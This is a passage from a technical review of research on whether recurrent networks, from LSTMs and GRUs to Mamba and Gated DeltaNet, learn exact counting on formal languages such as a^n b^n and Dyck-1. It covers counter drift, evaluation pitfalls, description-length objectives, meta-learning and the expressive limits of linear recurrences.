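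If the forget gate is at 1 − ε, where ε is small, this error is roughly ε · j² after j opening brackets followed by j closing brackets. A string of 50 symbols can be at most 25 brackets deep, so a gate of 0.9984 is enough to keep the error below one step on every training string. At a depth of 500, which a string of 1,000 symbols can reach, the gate has to be above 0.999996. A network can therefore be right on every training string even though its forget gate leaks too much for it to count correctly on strings of 1,000 symbols.

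El-Naggar and colleagues designed a test that makes the different kinds of drift visible. Their "zigzag" strings repeat j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, for ten values of j from 10 to 1,000, up to a total of 2,000 symbols. With j = 500 the tally first returns to zero at position 1,000, and the three architectures tended to fail at different points:

- Most LSTMs failed a short distance before position 1,000. Their counters came down faster than they had gone up, as they would with a leaking forget gate, and they did better when j was small.
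- ReLU networks failed mostly at position 1,000 itself, where the counter still had something left in it, though some failed earlier. They have no forget gate, so the error depends on the difference between the upward and downward steps and not on the depth.
- GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets. Their downward steps are relatively large when the count is high, so a few closings undo a large part of the climb.

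This may also explain why the best single network was a ReLU network, even though ReLU networks did worse on average. They have no gate to saturate, and training occasionally produces steps that match closely enough.

Longer training did not remove the drift. El-Naggar and colleagues found that, among 60 LSTMs from different stages of training, those with lower validation loss (prediction error on strings held out of training) usually made their first error later in the string. Validation loss accounted for about half of the variation among the LSTMs (R² = 0.51), but only about a tenth among the ReLU networks. They saw no further benefit from training some networks for 100 passes through the data instead of 30. They also briefly inspected the networks for saturation and found it in only a few.

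Networks with nearly the same loss can count to different lengths. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained ten LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n with different random starting weights. All ended with a similar loss but made their first errors at different lengths. The paper also tested an LSTM with 36 hidden units on a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's. Some of its units were still visibly counting up and down, but the network predicted the end of the string after 997 b's.

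### What counts as a correct answer

The least informative score is the average accuracy of next-symbol predictions. In *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, Willem Zuidema recalls a simple recurrent network that was right about 85% of the time although it had only learned to predict that the next symbol would be the same as the current one. Many of Wiles and Elman's networks returned to this behaviour, which looks like partial success when accuracy is averaged over symbols. Zuidema also trained a network on the single string aaaabbbb and concluded that a counter is quite simple to implement in a simple recurrent network. This left him sceptical of claims that neural networks are fundamentally unable to learn symbolic structure.

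Gers and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They checked the full set of permitted symbols at every step and counted a string as rejected after a single mistake. Suzgun and colleagues scored their bracket strings the same way, as did El-Naggar and colleagues.

The benchmark by Lan and colleagues illustrates how much a small tolerance can hide. To score b, a network must train on 1,000/b strings and pass on the next 1,000 · b longer ones. With a tolerance of 0.5%, their LSTM scored 10 on a^n b^n. It trained on 100 strings with n up to 20 and passed on the next 10,000, which run to n = 10,020. Without the tolerance, its score dropped below 1. A network that always predicts the symbol b, which Lan and colleagues warn about, would get 99.98% of the scored steps right on these 10,000 strings.

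A score below 1 covers a wide range of abilities, though. If the longest training string has n = 24, a score of 1 requires correct predictions up to n = 1,024. An LSTM like the one Weiss and colleagues trained, which was correct up to n = 256, would score below 1. The LSTMs in the benchmark failed much earlier, soon after the training range. They were also trained on at most 1,000 strings, compared with the 16,000 that Gers and Schmidhuber used for the same language. On the other five languages in the benchmark, including Dyck-1, the LSTM scored below 1 with or without the tolerance.

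El-Naggar and colleagues also point to a gap in their bracket tests, which contain only correct strings. A network that always predicts the permitted symbols would detect the first illegal bracket, since everything before it could still be the start of a correct string. But the tests don't show what the counter does after that bracket, and a network that used only the final count would accept a string such as `)(`.

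### Near-misses

Tests with incorrect strings can miss counting errors, because most incorrect strings are easy to reject. Weiss and colleagues made their incorrect training strings by choosing the numbers of a's and b's independently. With both between 1 and 100, only about one incorrect string in a hundred has exactly one b too many. This helps explain how a GRU could pass their validation set, as training required, and still accept strings with one extra b from n = 39 onwards.

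They also ran a harder test, in which each run of letters differed from a common n by at most two. The LSTM classified 100% of the a^n b^n strings and 98.6% of the a^n b^n c^n strings correctly. The GRU got 87.0% and 86.9%, but these figures overstate how well it counts. If the differences are spread evenly from −2 to 2, a fifth of the two-letter strings have equal runs, so a network that rejected everything would score about 80%. On the three-letter strings, the same network would score about 96%, well above the GRU's 86.9%.

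Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, varied the incorrect strings systematically. They trained networks to classify strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500, with ten random starts for each condition. In the easiest condition the incorrect strings were random. In the middle one, changing at most a quarter of the symbols would turn them into correct strings. In the hardest they were near-misses, such as a string with one a too few and one b too many. As a control, Dave and colleagues left the recurrent layer of some LSTMs at its random starting weights and trained only the final classifier. The results for a^n b^n c^n were:

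| Incorrect strings | Fully trained LSTM, mean accuracy | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Similar to correct strings | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near-misses | 74.4% | 74.5% |

With random incorrect strings, a network that has never learned to count gets 93%, so a high score there is weak evidence of counting. On near-misses, the trained LSTM did no better on average than the untrained recurrent layer. Its scores had a standard deviation of 13 points and its best run reached 87.5%, so training did lead to something useful from some starts. With four letters instead of three, the average on near-misses was 71.7%, slightly below the control.

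The near-misses appeared in the training data as well as the test, so the drop reflects both a stricter test and what these LSTMs learned when the task left them fewer shortcuts. Dave and colleagues found that the cell of an LSTM on Dyck-1 counted a run of opening brackets but lost the count at a closing bracket. They argue that a classifier can hide such a collapse as long as the correct and incorrect strings are far apart.

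### The choice of training strings

The mix of long and short strings in the training data also affects how far a network counts. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber always drew n from 1 to 50, but compared four ways of choosing it: evenly, mostly short, mostly long, or mostly from the two ends. After each round of training, they tested the network on every string in order of length until it had made five errors.

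Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber got the best results on all three of their languages, a^n b^n and its versions with three and four letters, when they sampled training lengths evenly. When most training strings were long, the networks made errors on some short strings of the three- and four-letter languages but were right on many longer ones. Judged only by where the first error occurred, these networks would seem to have learned almost nothing, so the researchers also report where the fifth occurred.

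A training range of 50 to 100 produced a similar pattern. The networks learned to handle longer strings and most of the shorter ones they had never seen, but on a^n b^n c^n they always failed on the very shortest. Training only on long strings can also make learning harder. When Gers and colleagues trained LSTMs by gradient descent on a^n b^n c^n with only n = 20 and n = 21, at most 30% of the runs gave a correct solution. With n from 1 to 10 and a suitable learning rate, at least 90% did.

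These effects make it harder to compare architectures. Wiles and Elman trained mostly on short strings, while Gers and Schmidhuber sampled n evenly. Some of the gap between their results, n = 18 and n = 1,000, may therefore come from the training data rather than the LSTM's memory cell.

Comparing training sets is also difficult, because a set with more long strings has more symbols and fewer short examples. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, study this problem with LSTMs and transformers (networks that compare all positions in a text directly instead of carrying a state forward). They generate strings from finite-state machines with a probability on each transition. The usual approach is to change the probabilities, count how often a feature appears in the training data, and relate that count to the network's error.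 But changing the probabilities also changes other properties of the data, including average string length.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead devised a sampling method that fixes how many times a chosen feature occurs without changing the probabilities. The two approaches gave different estimates of how much data a network needs in all three of their experimental settings. The trend reversed in one setting, which used a large collection of machines with dozens of states. Their languages do not require a counter, but the 2018 comparison of length distributions has the same weakness as the approach that changes the probabilities. To find out whether long strings themselves extend an LSTM's range, an experimenter would have to vary the number of long strings while keeping the number of short strings and the total amount of training fixed.

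## Why does training miss the exact counting solution, and can it be made to find it?

Lan and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that trained counters drift because the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, is not at its lowest at the exact solution. If so, a more thorough search would not help. They reject the alternative explanation that training heads towards the exact solution but stops short, in which case more data, more time or better settings should close the gap. They propose a different objective, while other researchers keep the usual one and look for better starting weights.

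### Two conditions for an exact counter

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out what exact counting requires of the simplest possible recurrent network. Its state is a single number, with no squashing function:

hₜ = U hₜ₋₁ + a, for an opening bracket

hₜ = U hₜ₋₁ + b, for a closing bracket

The state should end at zero when a string has as many opening as closing brackets, in any order, and at some other value when it does not. El-Naggar and colleagues prove that this happens on every string if and only if U = 1 and a/b = −1. The network must keep the whole of its old state, and the two brackets must move it by equal and opposite amounts. Five short strings are enough to rule out everything else:

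- After ( the state is a, and after ) it is b. Neither string is balanced, so neither number can be 0.
- After the state is Ua + b. This must be 0, so b = −Ua.
- After (()) the state is U³a + U²a + Ub + b. Replacing b with −Ua leaves Ua(U² − 1), which must also be 0, so U is 1 or −1.
- After (( the state is Ua + a. With U = −1 this would be 0, although the string is not balanced. So U is 1 and b is −a.

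They then trained such networks on strings of up to two, four or eight brackets. When trained on strings of up to eight, every network classified all its training strings correctly, but average accuracy on strings of 50 brackets was between 77% and 93%, depending on the task. The weights generally did not meet the two conditions, though they came closer as the training strings got longer.

One task shows how a loss can pull a network away from exact counting. The network had to decide whether a string had more opening than closing brackets, so the right answer for a balanced string was "no". In the version without bias terms, an exact counter ends at 0 on a balanced string, and the output function turns this into 0.5, halfway between "yes" and "no". The loss is lower if closing brackets count for slightly more than opening ones, because balanced strings then end a little below 0, on the "no"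 side. On average, the trained networks deviated from exact counting in this direction.

According to Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and different co-authors published a similar analysis of ReLU networks the same year. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for counting and shows that the counting solution does not minimise cross-entropy or mean squared error, two of the most common losses.

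### The network that fails at n = 73

An LSTM has too many interacting parts for such a simple set of conditions. Lan and colleagues therefore compared trained LSTMs with one they built by hand, which is correct on a^n b^n at every length. They trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the penalty on large weights. They also varied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving.

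The best network had learned from 950 strings with n up to 21. Lan and colleagues picked it for its low loss on held-out strings with n from 22 to 71, so the choice favoured some ability to count beyond the training range. The network predicted correctly up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early. One of the three numbers in its memory cell had become a rough counter, which fell slightly below zero towards the end of the string.

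Its training loss was nevertheless as good as that of the perfect network. The loss here is cross-entropy, which averages −log p over all the symbols, where p is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. Lan and colleagues also computed what happens when a penalty is added, and looked for the lowest value at or near each network:

| Training objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
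|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy barely separates the two networks because long strings are so rare. With a 0.3 chance of stopping before each new pair of letters, a string with n of 73 or more appears about once in 200 billion, so errors at that length do not affect the loss on a sample of 950 strings. The sample is also unlikely to split between continuing and stopping in exactly the ratio of 70 to 30, and a network that matches the sample's own ratio gets a lower training loss than one with the true probabilities. The best network trained without early stopping or a penalty reached a loss of 0.357, lower than the hand-built network's, but its test accuracy was only 65%. With unlimited data, the true probabilities would give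 the lowest cross-entropy, so the problem comes from minimising it on a finite sample.

The usual defence against such overfitting is to penalise large weights, using either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). Both penalties are large for the hand-built network, which uses weights of 127 to saturate its gates. Each of these weights adds 127 to the L1 sum and 16,129 to the L2 sum, before the sum is multiplied by the penalty strength, which is 0.1 in the table. Smaller weights would also have worked, since an input of 18 already gives a gate that rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. But even if every weight were divided by seven, the L1 figure would be about 36, still twice that of the trained network.

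Lan and colleagues calculated the loss at 2,601 points on a plane through the hand-built network, in two random directions, to see where training might go from this perfect solution. Under MDL, the hand-built network had the lowest loss. Under L1, the network with the lowest loss still scored 100% with the weakest penalty, but 0% with the strongest.

With L2, the network scored 99.87% at every strength. A network that always predicts b would get the same score on this test, which covers n from 1 to 1,500, so the score does not show that L2 did little harm. The network may have stopped counting altogether.

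A plane is a very small part of a space with more than a hundred dimensions, one for each weight. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect network could lie at an L1 or L2 optimum elsewhere in that space, and that an imperfect network could have a better MDL score than theirs, but they consider both unlikely.

The training objective may not be the only obstacle, since LSTMs that Gers and colleagues trained with a Kalman filter counted much further than LSTMs trained by gradient descent on the same strings.

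### Counting the bits in a weight

Minimum description length measures how much information the weights contain, whatever their size. The objective is a sum:

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. The second term is cross-entropy again, since a symbol with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode.

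For the first term, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign. The numerator and the denominator are each written as a run of 1s as long as the number's binary form, then a 0 to end the run, then the binary form itself. So 2 becomes 11 0 10 and 5 becomes 111 0 101, and the weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.387, written as 387/1000, takes 41. L1 and L2 would instead penalise 127 more than 0.387.

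Under this objective, extra precision in a weight improves the score only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the network. Suppose the true probability of adding another pair of letters is 7/10, but 1,000 such choices in the training data happen to split 710 to 290. Changing the network's stored fraction from 7/10 to 71/100 would save about a third of a bit on the data, but the new fraction takes 14 more bits to write, so the network with the true value scores better. The code length also counts information packed into the later digits of a small weight, in the way that Siegelmann and Sontag's proof packs a stack into a fraction. L1 and L2 barely penalise this information.

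### Searching without a gradient

Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective directly because the number of bits needed to encode a weight does not change smoothly with its value. Moving a weight from 2/5 to 401/1000 raises that number from 13 to 41, and another tiny move can lower it again. Researchers have instead used genetic algorithms, which keep a population of networks, change some of them at random and let those with better scores replace the others.

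In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir evolved the wiring and weights of small networks in this way. The search produced networks that are correct on every string of several languages, including a^n b^n, Dyck-1 and a^n b^m c^(n+m), which has as many c's as a's and b's combined. In the 2023 benchmark, a network of this kind generalised significantly better than the ordinary LSTM, which did poorly.

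Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, turned the problem around and began training at a perfect solution. With a suitable objective, training should keep such a network or replace it with one that is at least as good. They ran gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data and measured how far the test loss was above its theoretical minimum:

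| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every network got worse, though without a penalty the change was tiny. The test counts each string in proportion to its probability, so these figures show little about how far the networks could still count. The description lengths changed much more. On a^n b^n, without a penalty, the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524. Some of this increase is automatic, because almost any small adjustment turns a simple fraction into a long one.

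Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to include MDL in the comparison. On a^n b^n, the MDL run ended with a network of 139 bits, the same length as the perfect one, and a test loss 0.1% above the minimum. The L2 run ended with a network of 600 bits and a test loss 11.4% above the minimum. Each run began with a perfect network in the population, so this is evidence only that MDL preserves such a network, not that the search can find one. For Dyck-1, though, an earlier search with MDL had found the perfect network. Each search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, which is a lot of computation for such small problems.

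MDL did not always preserve a perfect network. On Dyck-2, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit network whose test loss was 2% above the minimum. The smaller network encoded the training data slightly less well, but the combined size of network and data fell from 2,701 bits to 2,457. An imperfect network can therefore have the best MDL score when the sample is small, which Lan and colleagues had considered unlikely.

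### Better starting weights

The other remedy, meta-learning, takes its standard from a learner that is not a neural network. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, wrote software that searches for short programs to explain a set of strings. It builds them from simple operations, such as joining two strings or flipping a weighted coin, and ranks them by Bayes' rule:

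P(H|D) ∝ P(H) · P(D|H)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a program before the learner has any data, and it is lower for more complex programs. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the program is right. The product of the two is closely related to MDL, because taking −log₂ of both factors turns it into a sum of two code lengths.

For a^n b^n, the learner found a program that writes an a and a b, then flips a coin to decide whether to put another string of the same kind between them. This rule is correct at every length because it never refers to a particular n. In *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) defended the learner against a commentary that they say wrongly describes it as converting its hypotheses into probabilistic context-free grammars.

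The symbolic learner needs few examples but a lot of time, between a minute and seven days for one formal language. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give an LSTM the same preference for simple languages. They defined a prior much like Yang and Piantadosi's, drew languages from it, and used them for model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). In its simplest form, this procedure has two steps:

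θ_f = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

θ′ = θ − β ∇L_test(θ_f)

θ is the network's starting weights, and α and β set the step sizes. The inner step trains a copy of the network on strings from one language, f. The outer step tests that copy on other strings from the same language and adjusts the starting weights so that the same training would have worked better. McCoy and Griffiths repeated this 25,000 times, then trained the resulting network on new languages in the ordinary way, with cross-entropy loss.

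On the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, the meta-trained LSTM needed only slightly more data than the symbolic learner, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The meta-trained LSTM took at most five minutes per language. It could also learn from 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which the symbolic learner cannot handle.

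McCoy and Griffiths say that meta-learning has distilled a Bayesian prior into the network. They point out that MAML can be interpreted as a form of Bayesian inference, and that they control the bias by choosing which languages the network learns from.

### A preference for simplicity, or a counter?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think instead that meta-learning gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which later training can easily reach. The two explanations predict different results when the meta-training languages change.

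If meta-training gives the network a preference for simplicity, the simplicity of the meta-training languages should matter. Goodale and colleagues created 5,000 languages of varying description length and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on languages with shorter descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. Both groups did much better than LSTMs without meta-training, with no real difference between the two. However, Goodale and colleagues note that complexity has no upper limit, so their "complexity" bias was really a bias towards medium complexity.

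They also meta-trained LSTMs on a single language, changing which symbol stood for which letter each time. Networks meta-trained on one context-free or context-sensitive language, such as a^n b^n c^n, learned other languages at least as well as networks meta-trained on 5,000 languages. With a true prior they should have done very badly, because all the probability would be on one language. Meta-training on a regular language, which needs no counter, gave no consistent benefit. The single-language set-up always tested the inner copy on longer strings than it had trained on, but this was also true for the regular languages, so it cannot explain why their results differed.

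The evidence that meta-learning produces counters in LSTMs is indirect. GRUs gained nothing from the same meta-training, which fits the counter explanation because GRUs lack the LSTM's way of counting, but they could also have failed for other reasons. Goodale and colleagues did not look inside their LSTMs for a counter, and their main scores cover only strings up to length 10.

### How far the meta-trained network counts

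*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) deals in part with counting on longer strings. Three of the four people who wrote it, Lan, Katzir and Well, also worked on the MDL paper with Abudy, so the criticism comes from supporters of the rival remedy. The team took one of the 40 meta-trained networks released by McCoy and Griffiths, trained it on a^n b^n, and checked for each n up to 1,000 whether it predicted the end of the string at the right step and only there.

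| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | End correct up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | n = 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | n = 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | n = 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | n = 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | n = 45 |

Beyond these lengths, the network predicted the end too early, by a growing margin. The program that Yang and Piantadosi's learner found has no such limit, although Well and colleagues inferred this from the program without running the learner.

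McCoy and Griffiths reported the F-score, which compares the strings to which the network assigns the highest probability with the 25 most frequent strings in the language. For a^n b^n, those are the strings up to n = 25, and only about one string in 25,000 is longer. A network can therefore get a perfect F-score even if its counter fails at n = 39.

The first row of the table is the most informative about meta-learning, because ten strings with n no higher than 4 can hardly have taught a network to count to 51. Most of that ability probably came from the meta-training, as Goodale and colleagues' explanation implies. With 1,000 strings the F-score was perfect, but the range fell to 38. This resembles what Abudy and colleagues saw when ordinary training moved networks away from perfect weights. However, the figures come from a single meta-trained network, and on a^n b^n c^n the range rose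 from 21 with ten training strings to 82 with 100,000.

Well and colleagues also object to the word "prior". In Bayesian learning, the prior is part of what the learner optimises, so it constrains the learner however long learning lasts. MAML, by contrast, only sets the initial weights, and the training that follows minimises cross-entropy alone.

Well and colleagues tested the difference by training for 55 passes through the data, whereas McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15, depending on the number of strings. With the longer training, training loss fell while test loss gradually rose. The rise was clearest in languages where few of the test strings had occurred in training. One of these languages had 13,717 different test strings, of which six were in the ten-string training set.

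Well and colleagues reject the argument that stopping after a few steps is itself a kind of prior by keeping the weights near their starting point. The argument rests on a mathematical result by Grant and colleagues (2018) that holds for linear regression under particular assumptions. Even if the result carried over to LSTMs, the prior encoded by the starting point would not necessarily be the preference for simple languages that McCoy and Griffiths had chosen. Goodale and colleagues raise the same objection.

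McCoy and Griffiths do not appear to have published a reply, though Well and colleagues thank them for comments on a draft. McCoy and Griffiths's original paper contains part of an answer. It defines an inductive bias as whatever determines how a learner generalises beyond its experience, and starting weights fit that definition even if the objective contains no prior. They also took the F-score from Yang and Piantadosi so that both learners faced the same test. Their aim was a network that learns quickly, so the meta-training had not prepared it for 55 passes through ten strings. The counter is still inexact, but the paper's results on learning from few examples do not depend on an exact one.

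Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) suggest that a network's inductive bias lies partly in where training can lead from its starting weights. Their paper, *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, does not address the criticism, but this view bears on it. As evidence, they first meta-trained a network on functions that produce two alternating numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". From the same starting weights, they then trained three copies for one step each, on the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 5). Adding the weights of the first two copies and subtracting those of the third gave a network that produced 1 and 6, a pair it had never trained on. Across 100 such combinations, transformers built this way had an average F-score of 1.00.

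LSTMs were less consistent when the functions differed in length. Each function set how many filler symbols followed the first number and how many followed the second. Of ten meta-trained LSTMs, three supported arithmetic on the first count and the total, which a single running counter could track, as Tenenbaum and McCoy note. Five supported arithmetic on the two separate counts, which would need two counters or a reset. The other two supported neither.

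Networks trained on the same data without meta-learning could not learn the functions in so few steps. Even after Tenenbaum and McCoy trained them long enough to learn the functions, the arithmetic worked less well than it did with meta-learning. No one has tested whether this orderly arrangement of weights makes the networks learn quickly.

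## Do state space models and other linear recurrent networks count better?

An LSTM is slow to train because its gates depend on the previous hidden state, so it cannot process symbol 500 until it has finished symbol 499. Most of the recurrent layers in current language models avoid this wait by making the update linear. These layers include the state space models Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, as well as Gated DeltaNet and most layers of xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM. Developers often combine them with a few attention layers, the kind transformers use.

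Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update as

hₜ = A(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

The multiplier A scales each number in the old state, and B is the amount the network adds. Both depend on the current symbol but not on the state, so two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = A₂A₁ · h₀ + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

A computer can merge neighbouring steps of a linear recurrence in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. This does not work for a simple recurrent network, because one tanh inside another does not simplify to a single tanh. Linear recurrent networks use nonlinear functions only between layers.

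The drawback is that a layer's state cannot influence its own update. The QRNN described earlier, an early member of the family, has this limitation, so it cannot react when a count reaches zero.

### Counting with a multiplier of 1

An ordinary tally needs no such reaction. If the multiplier is always 1 and B is 1 for each a and −1 for each b, the state equals the number of a's minus the number of b's. Sarrof and colleagues prove that state space models can use such tallies to predict which symbols may come next in Dyck-1, in a^n b^n and in the versions of a^n b^n with three and four letters.

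These networks rescale the state to a standard size before passing it on, so counts of 5 and 50 would look the same to the next layer. In the proof, the network therefore passes on three numbers: the count, the count plus 1 and the count minus 1. A count of 0 gives (0, 1, −1), a count of 5 gives (5, 6, 4) and a count of −1 gives (−1, 0, −2). Rescaling doesn't change the signs, so the next layer can still tell whether the count is negative, zero or positive, which is all these languages require.

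Not all designs in use can set A and B this freely. In Mamba-2, a single number, Δ, controls both. The multiplier is e^(−aΔ), where a is positive, and the new input is scaled by Δ, so increasing Δ to add more of the input also makes the state decay faster. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, compare this to a GRU and expect Mamba-2 to count badly for the same reason. But the constraint is looser than in a GRU because the input has no upper limit. Mamba-2 can combine a small Δ with a large input to get, for example, a multiplier of 0.999 and an increment of 1. This is the leaky counter described earlier, which works on short strings but drifts on long ones.

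Gated DeltaNet stores values under keys, and it erases part of the old value under a key before it writes a new one. With a single key, the update is

hₜ = αₜ(1 − βₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + βₜ · vₜ

where α is a forget gate, β is the strength of the write and v is the new value. If α and β are both 1, writing a 1 over a 7 gives 1 and not 8. Hartl and colleagues therefore expect this design to have trouble counting too, although a small β with a large v would again make a leaky counter. The linear layers of xLSTM have separate input and forget gates, so they can add without forgetting, as an LSTM can.

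### Why a positive multiplier cannot keep flipping a sign

Tracking the state of a finite machine is a different ability from counting. The simplest case is parity, which means tracking whether the number of 1's so far is odd or even. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe it as a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. Parity needs only one bit of memory, far less than counting, but the network must be able to flip that bit any number of times.

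Suppose the state is one number and the input is an unbroken run of 1's. The multiplier and the added amount are then constants, a and b, and subtracting one step from the next gives

hₜ₊₁ − hₜ = a · (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

If a is positive, every change has the same sign as the one before it, so the state keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant, and never alternates. If a is also below 1, the changes shrink and the state approaches b/(1 − a).

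Sarrof and colleagues prove more generally that a state space model whose multipliers are never negative cannot recognise parity at every length with finite precision, however many layers it has. Mamba is one such model. Older designs such as S4 allow other multipliers but use the same ones for every symbol, and a similar proof covers most of these designs.

A network with a counter can count the 1's but has difficulty checking whether the total is even. After rescaling, totals of 1,000 and 1,001 are almost identical but need opposite answers, as do 1,001 and 1,002. The functions that neural networks normally use to read a state cannot keep alternating like this over an unlimited range. A simple recurrent network has the opposite limitation, since it can track any finite-state machine but cannot count without bound.

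A negative multiplier solves the problem. The state starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by −1 for a 1 or by 1 for a 0, adding nothing. On 1011 the state runs −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final negative sign shows that the number of 1's is odd.

Sums modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 matters, need a rotation instead. Two numbers in the network's state represent a point on a circle, and each unit added turns the point by 72 degrees. Adding 3 and then 4 turns it by 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144 degrees. This is the position for 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. Rotations are linear, so the network can still train in parallel. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, built such rotations into the state update, with angles that depend on the input.

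### When the order of the updates matters

Multiplications by ordinary numbers, and rotations of a point on a circle, give the same result in any order, but for many things worth tracking, the order matters. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third leaves the ball in third place, while making the same swaps in the opposite order leaves it in second.

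Merrill and colleagues show that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as others had shown for transformers. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is, using gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. This is because many steps of a linear update combine into long products of ordinary numbers, which such circuits can compute. Under a widely held conjecture, S4 and Mamba cannot track every series of rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network can, because a finite-state machine with 120 states can do this task.

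Merrill and colleagues tested how many layers each model needed to exceed 90% accuracy on such rearrangements. A simple recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried, while S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The same happened on a simpler task where the order of the updates also matters but which TC⁰ models may be able to solve, so the proof does not account for all of the difficulty.

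*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite-state problems into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program. The last two columns give the paper's theoretical results for two versions of Gated DeltaNet with fixed precision. The ordinary version has no negative multipliers, and the extended version allows multipliers from −1 to 1.

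| Kind of update | Example | Ordinary version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, never changed | yes | yes |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | yes | yes |
| Change by own value | x = x + 5, modulo some number | some cases | yes |
| Swap | x and y trade values | open | yes |

Parity belongs to the third level. Sarrof and colleagues had already shown that state space models without negative multipliers can solve all the finite-state problems in the first two levels, and no others. Counting is outside this scale because no finite-state machine can recognise a^n b^n.

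The "some cases" in the table come from rounding. The ordinary Gated DeltaNet can check whether a run of a's has even length if the computer rounds its numbers in a particular way. An earlier theorem ruled this out, but it assumed exact arithmetic. Rounding doesn't help when the state is a single number, because it never reverses the order of two numbers, so the state still moves in only one direction. Gated DeltaNet avoids this limit because its update mixes several numbers. The earlier disputes about whether LSTMs can count also depended on assumptions about arithmetic.

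### How far trained networks count

Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols and counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. On a^n b^n, Mamba got 100% at the training lengths but 4% to 21% on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, depending on the number of layers. Only 25 strings of a^n b^n fall in that range, so the best score is about five strings. Mamba got none right at 101 to 150 symbols. It did somewhat better on Dyck-1, with 49% to 63% at 51 to 100 symbols and 10% to 14% at 101 to 150. LSTMs got perfect scores on all the test languages in the earlier study that supplied them.

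Mamba did much better on problems of the first two levels, where its accuracy mostly stayed at 100% on the longer strings. Sarrof and colleagues suggest this is because the solutions to those problems keep the state within fixed limits, while a counter has to reach values it never reached in training.

Hartl and colleagues compared the newer designs in June 2026. They trained small two-layer networks at length 128 and tested them at 512 and 2,048. The majority task asks which symbol is the more frequent. Each cell gives the score in per cent at 512 and then at 2,048:

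| Network | a^n b^n | a^n b^n c^n | Majority | Parity | Sums modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, linear layers only | 96.3 / 89.2 | 98.4 / 93.2 | 98.2 / 76.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 29.2 / 28.3 |
| xLSTM, mixed | 94.3 / 83.4 | 99.7 / 71.6 | 97.5 / 74.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mamba-2 | 85.2 / 24.1 | 80.8 / 44.3 | 80.0 / 36.6 | 8.7 / 1.2 | 39.1 / 38.3 |
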